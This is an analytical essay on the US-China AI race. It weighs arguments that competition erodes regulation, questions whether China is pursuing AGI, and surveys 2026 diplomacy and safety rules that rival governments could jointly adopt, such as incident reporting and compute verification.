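In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that the race has already made governments less willing to regulate. Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month gained over a rival is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove. Abiri rejects the three assumptions this belief depends on, which are that the lead will last, that safety rules slow developers down considerably, and that the security gained by being first outweighs the dangers of moving fast.

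Part of his evidence is that the American lead in a public ranking of chatbots shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Followers also benefit from falling costs. He cites a fall in the price of running a model from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in about two years.

Such rankings are a poor guide to the most dangerous abilities, and Anthropic would say that tighter controls could make the lead last. Rapid catch-up also weakens Abiri's own case for regulation. If a foreign company can match an American model within months, American safety rules protect people from such models only until then, unless other countries adopt similar rules.

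Whether safety rules slow developers down depends on the rule. Much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. A factory can often keep operating while it installs a filter, but a developer that must pass a safety test before release may lose several weeks of a lead measured in months. Publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents, as California requires, takes far less time.

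There is good evidence that companies use the race as an argument against regulation:

- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons.
- In March 2025, Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state laws could undermine America's lead.
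- In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which its supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China. It did not become law.

The federal government has also removed rules of its own. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that one of President Trump's first acts in office was to rescind an order imposing basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies. But California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, so the US-China argument has not stopped all regulation.

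China has loosened some rules too. Its draft measures on generative AI would have required a licence for every service and demanded accurate answers. The final version of July 2023 dropped both requirements, which Abiri takes as a sign that Beijing wanted its developers to move quickly. The government kept the security assessments and the political content rules, so competition seems to have weakened the rules that slowed developers down but not those that protect the party. If that pattern continues, a closer race would reduce safety testing but not censorship.

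Abiri's argument fits Anthropic less well than OpenAI or Google. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", but he has since asked for mandatory safety tests that would bind his own company. A country can also try to stay ahead by restricting a rival's access to chips while keeping its own safety rules. But once politicians accept that losing to China would be a disaster, any company can use the same warning against a rule it dislikes.

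### Is China in the same race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that Americans have largely invented the idea that China is racing them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage making the same point, that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win."

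He and the researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent, and that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. The leaders want AI to raise productivity in existing industries and make the economy less dependent on cheap exports. He thinks the race to AGI is among American companies, which use China to justify it.

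China's plans and spending mostly support this view. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The state also hasn't pooled the country's computing power for one large project. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

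The story's history is also a reason to be suspicious of it. In 2017, according to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

But Chinese leaders do see AI as a contest. Abiri quotes a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A secret government programme wouldn't appear in published plans, although one that needed hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would be hard to hide. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, accepts that the competition is real but warns that a strategy based on an incomplete picture of China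 could do more harm than the threat itself.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic, which also dislikes the word "race" because it implies a finish line. Its fears about a Chinese equivalent of Mythos don't depend on Beijing pursuing AGI.

The criticism is more damaging to policies that assume China will speed up no matter what Washington does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, questions whether the two countries are in such a race yet. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to start racing if Americans keep insisting that it already has. Talk of a race can also weaken people in China who want stricter safety rules and add to suspicion of scientists of Chinese descent. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in July 2025 said the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, about a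 race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for them to argue for safeguards.

### If only one side holds back

Opponents of restraint answer that the United States would keep its promises and China would not. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that American companies would mostly obey an AI treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. It compares the violations it expects from China to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. It adds that China gains if everyone else slows down, because it is behind in models and chips.

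If the American lead is four to seven months, a three-month pause that China ignored would reduce it to between one and four months. Customers who would have bought the delayed American model might choose a Chinese one instead, which would spread the formats and habits that come with it. The Chinese model might also have weaker safeguards, as DeepSeek's did in American government tests. A lead of 12 to 24 months could easily absorb the same pause, so Anthropic has a point about the size of the lead.

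But this objection applies mainly to pauses and to treaties that nobody can check. An American law that requires incident reports delays a developer very little, even if China has no equivalent. In some respects, China restrains its companies more than the US does. They must file a public chatbot with the regulator before launch, yet they have remained only months behind their American competitors.

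### What happened in 2026

By mid-2026, people inside the leading American companies were asking for ways to slow down, including the more than 1,200 employees who signed the July petition. In September, only four months after Anthropic's paper on China, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

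The difference between these steps fits the race model. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but it has little reason to slow down unless its closest rivals do too. American companies were already ahead of Chinese ones, but that lead was not enough for any of them to slow down alone.

The US government did not use its lead to be cautious either. Rendall and colleagues record that Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic can reply that it has a larger lead in mind than a few months. But a larger lead would only make it easier for a government to slow down, and an administration that thinks it is winning may see even less reason to do so.

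The evidence for the critics' prediction about cooperation is also mixed. In spring 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he might lead official talks on AI with China, according to Transformer. At talks in New York on 20 September, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents, according to CNA's *US-China AI race*.

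Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement committed the two governments to talks but not to a shared safety rule.

It had a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, even though American chip controls had been in force for two years. Rivalry has not prevented narrow agreements on dangers that both governments fear. These cases don't show that the American lead produced the agreements, because China had its own reasons to want them. They also don't show whether less hostility would have produced broader ones.

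### What rivals could write together

Rivals can cooperate on safety without sharing everything they know. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

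Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recount this example and look for equivalents in AI. They identify four ways joint safety research could backfire: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give one side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They find that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. The table applies their criteria to rules that the two governments might want.

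| Possible joint rule | What it could give away | Could rivals write it together? |
|---|---|---|
| When and how to report a serious AI incident | Some details of the system that failed | Yes, if reports describe the harm and leave out the design |
| How to record and publish safety tests | Very little | Yes |
| How to check what a data centre is being used for | Where the chips are and how many there are | Yes, if each side can inspect the tools |
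| How to train a model to follow instructions safely | Methods that also make the model more useful | Only for methods already published |
| Which questions to use in tests for weapons knowledge | Facts about biological or nuclear weapons | No |

Training methods are difficult to share because safety and capability often improve together. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers less likely, but it also makes the model a better product, so a leader that shared an improved version of the method would help its rival compete.

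Tests for weapons knowledge are harder still. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains correct answers about how to build one. The two governments could agree to require developers to run such tests before release, while each keeps its own questions secret. They would also have to decide how much of the results to exchange, since a detailed score could reveal how capable a new model is.

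Verification deserves priority because it would answer the objection that China would cheat. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests, which helped make arms control agreements possible. An AI equivalent might let inspectors confirm that a data centre was not training a model above an agreed size, without seeing the model. The two governments could begin this research without trusting each other, and neither would have to slow its AI development before the method worked. The method may not work indefinitely, because Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superhuman AI on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor than a few large data centres.
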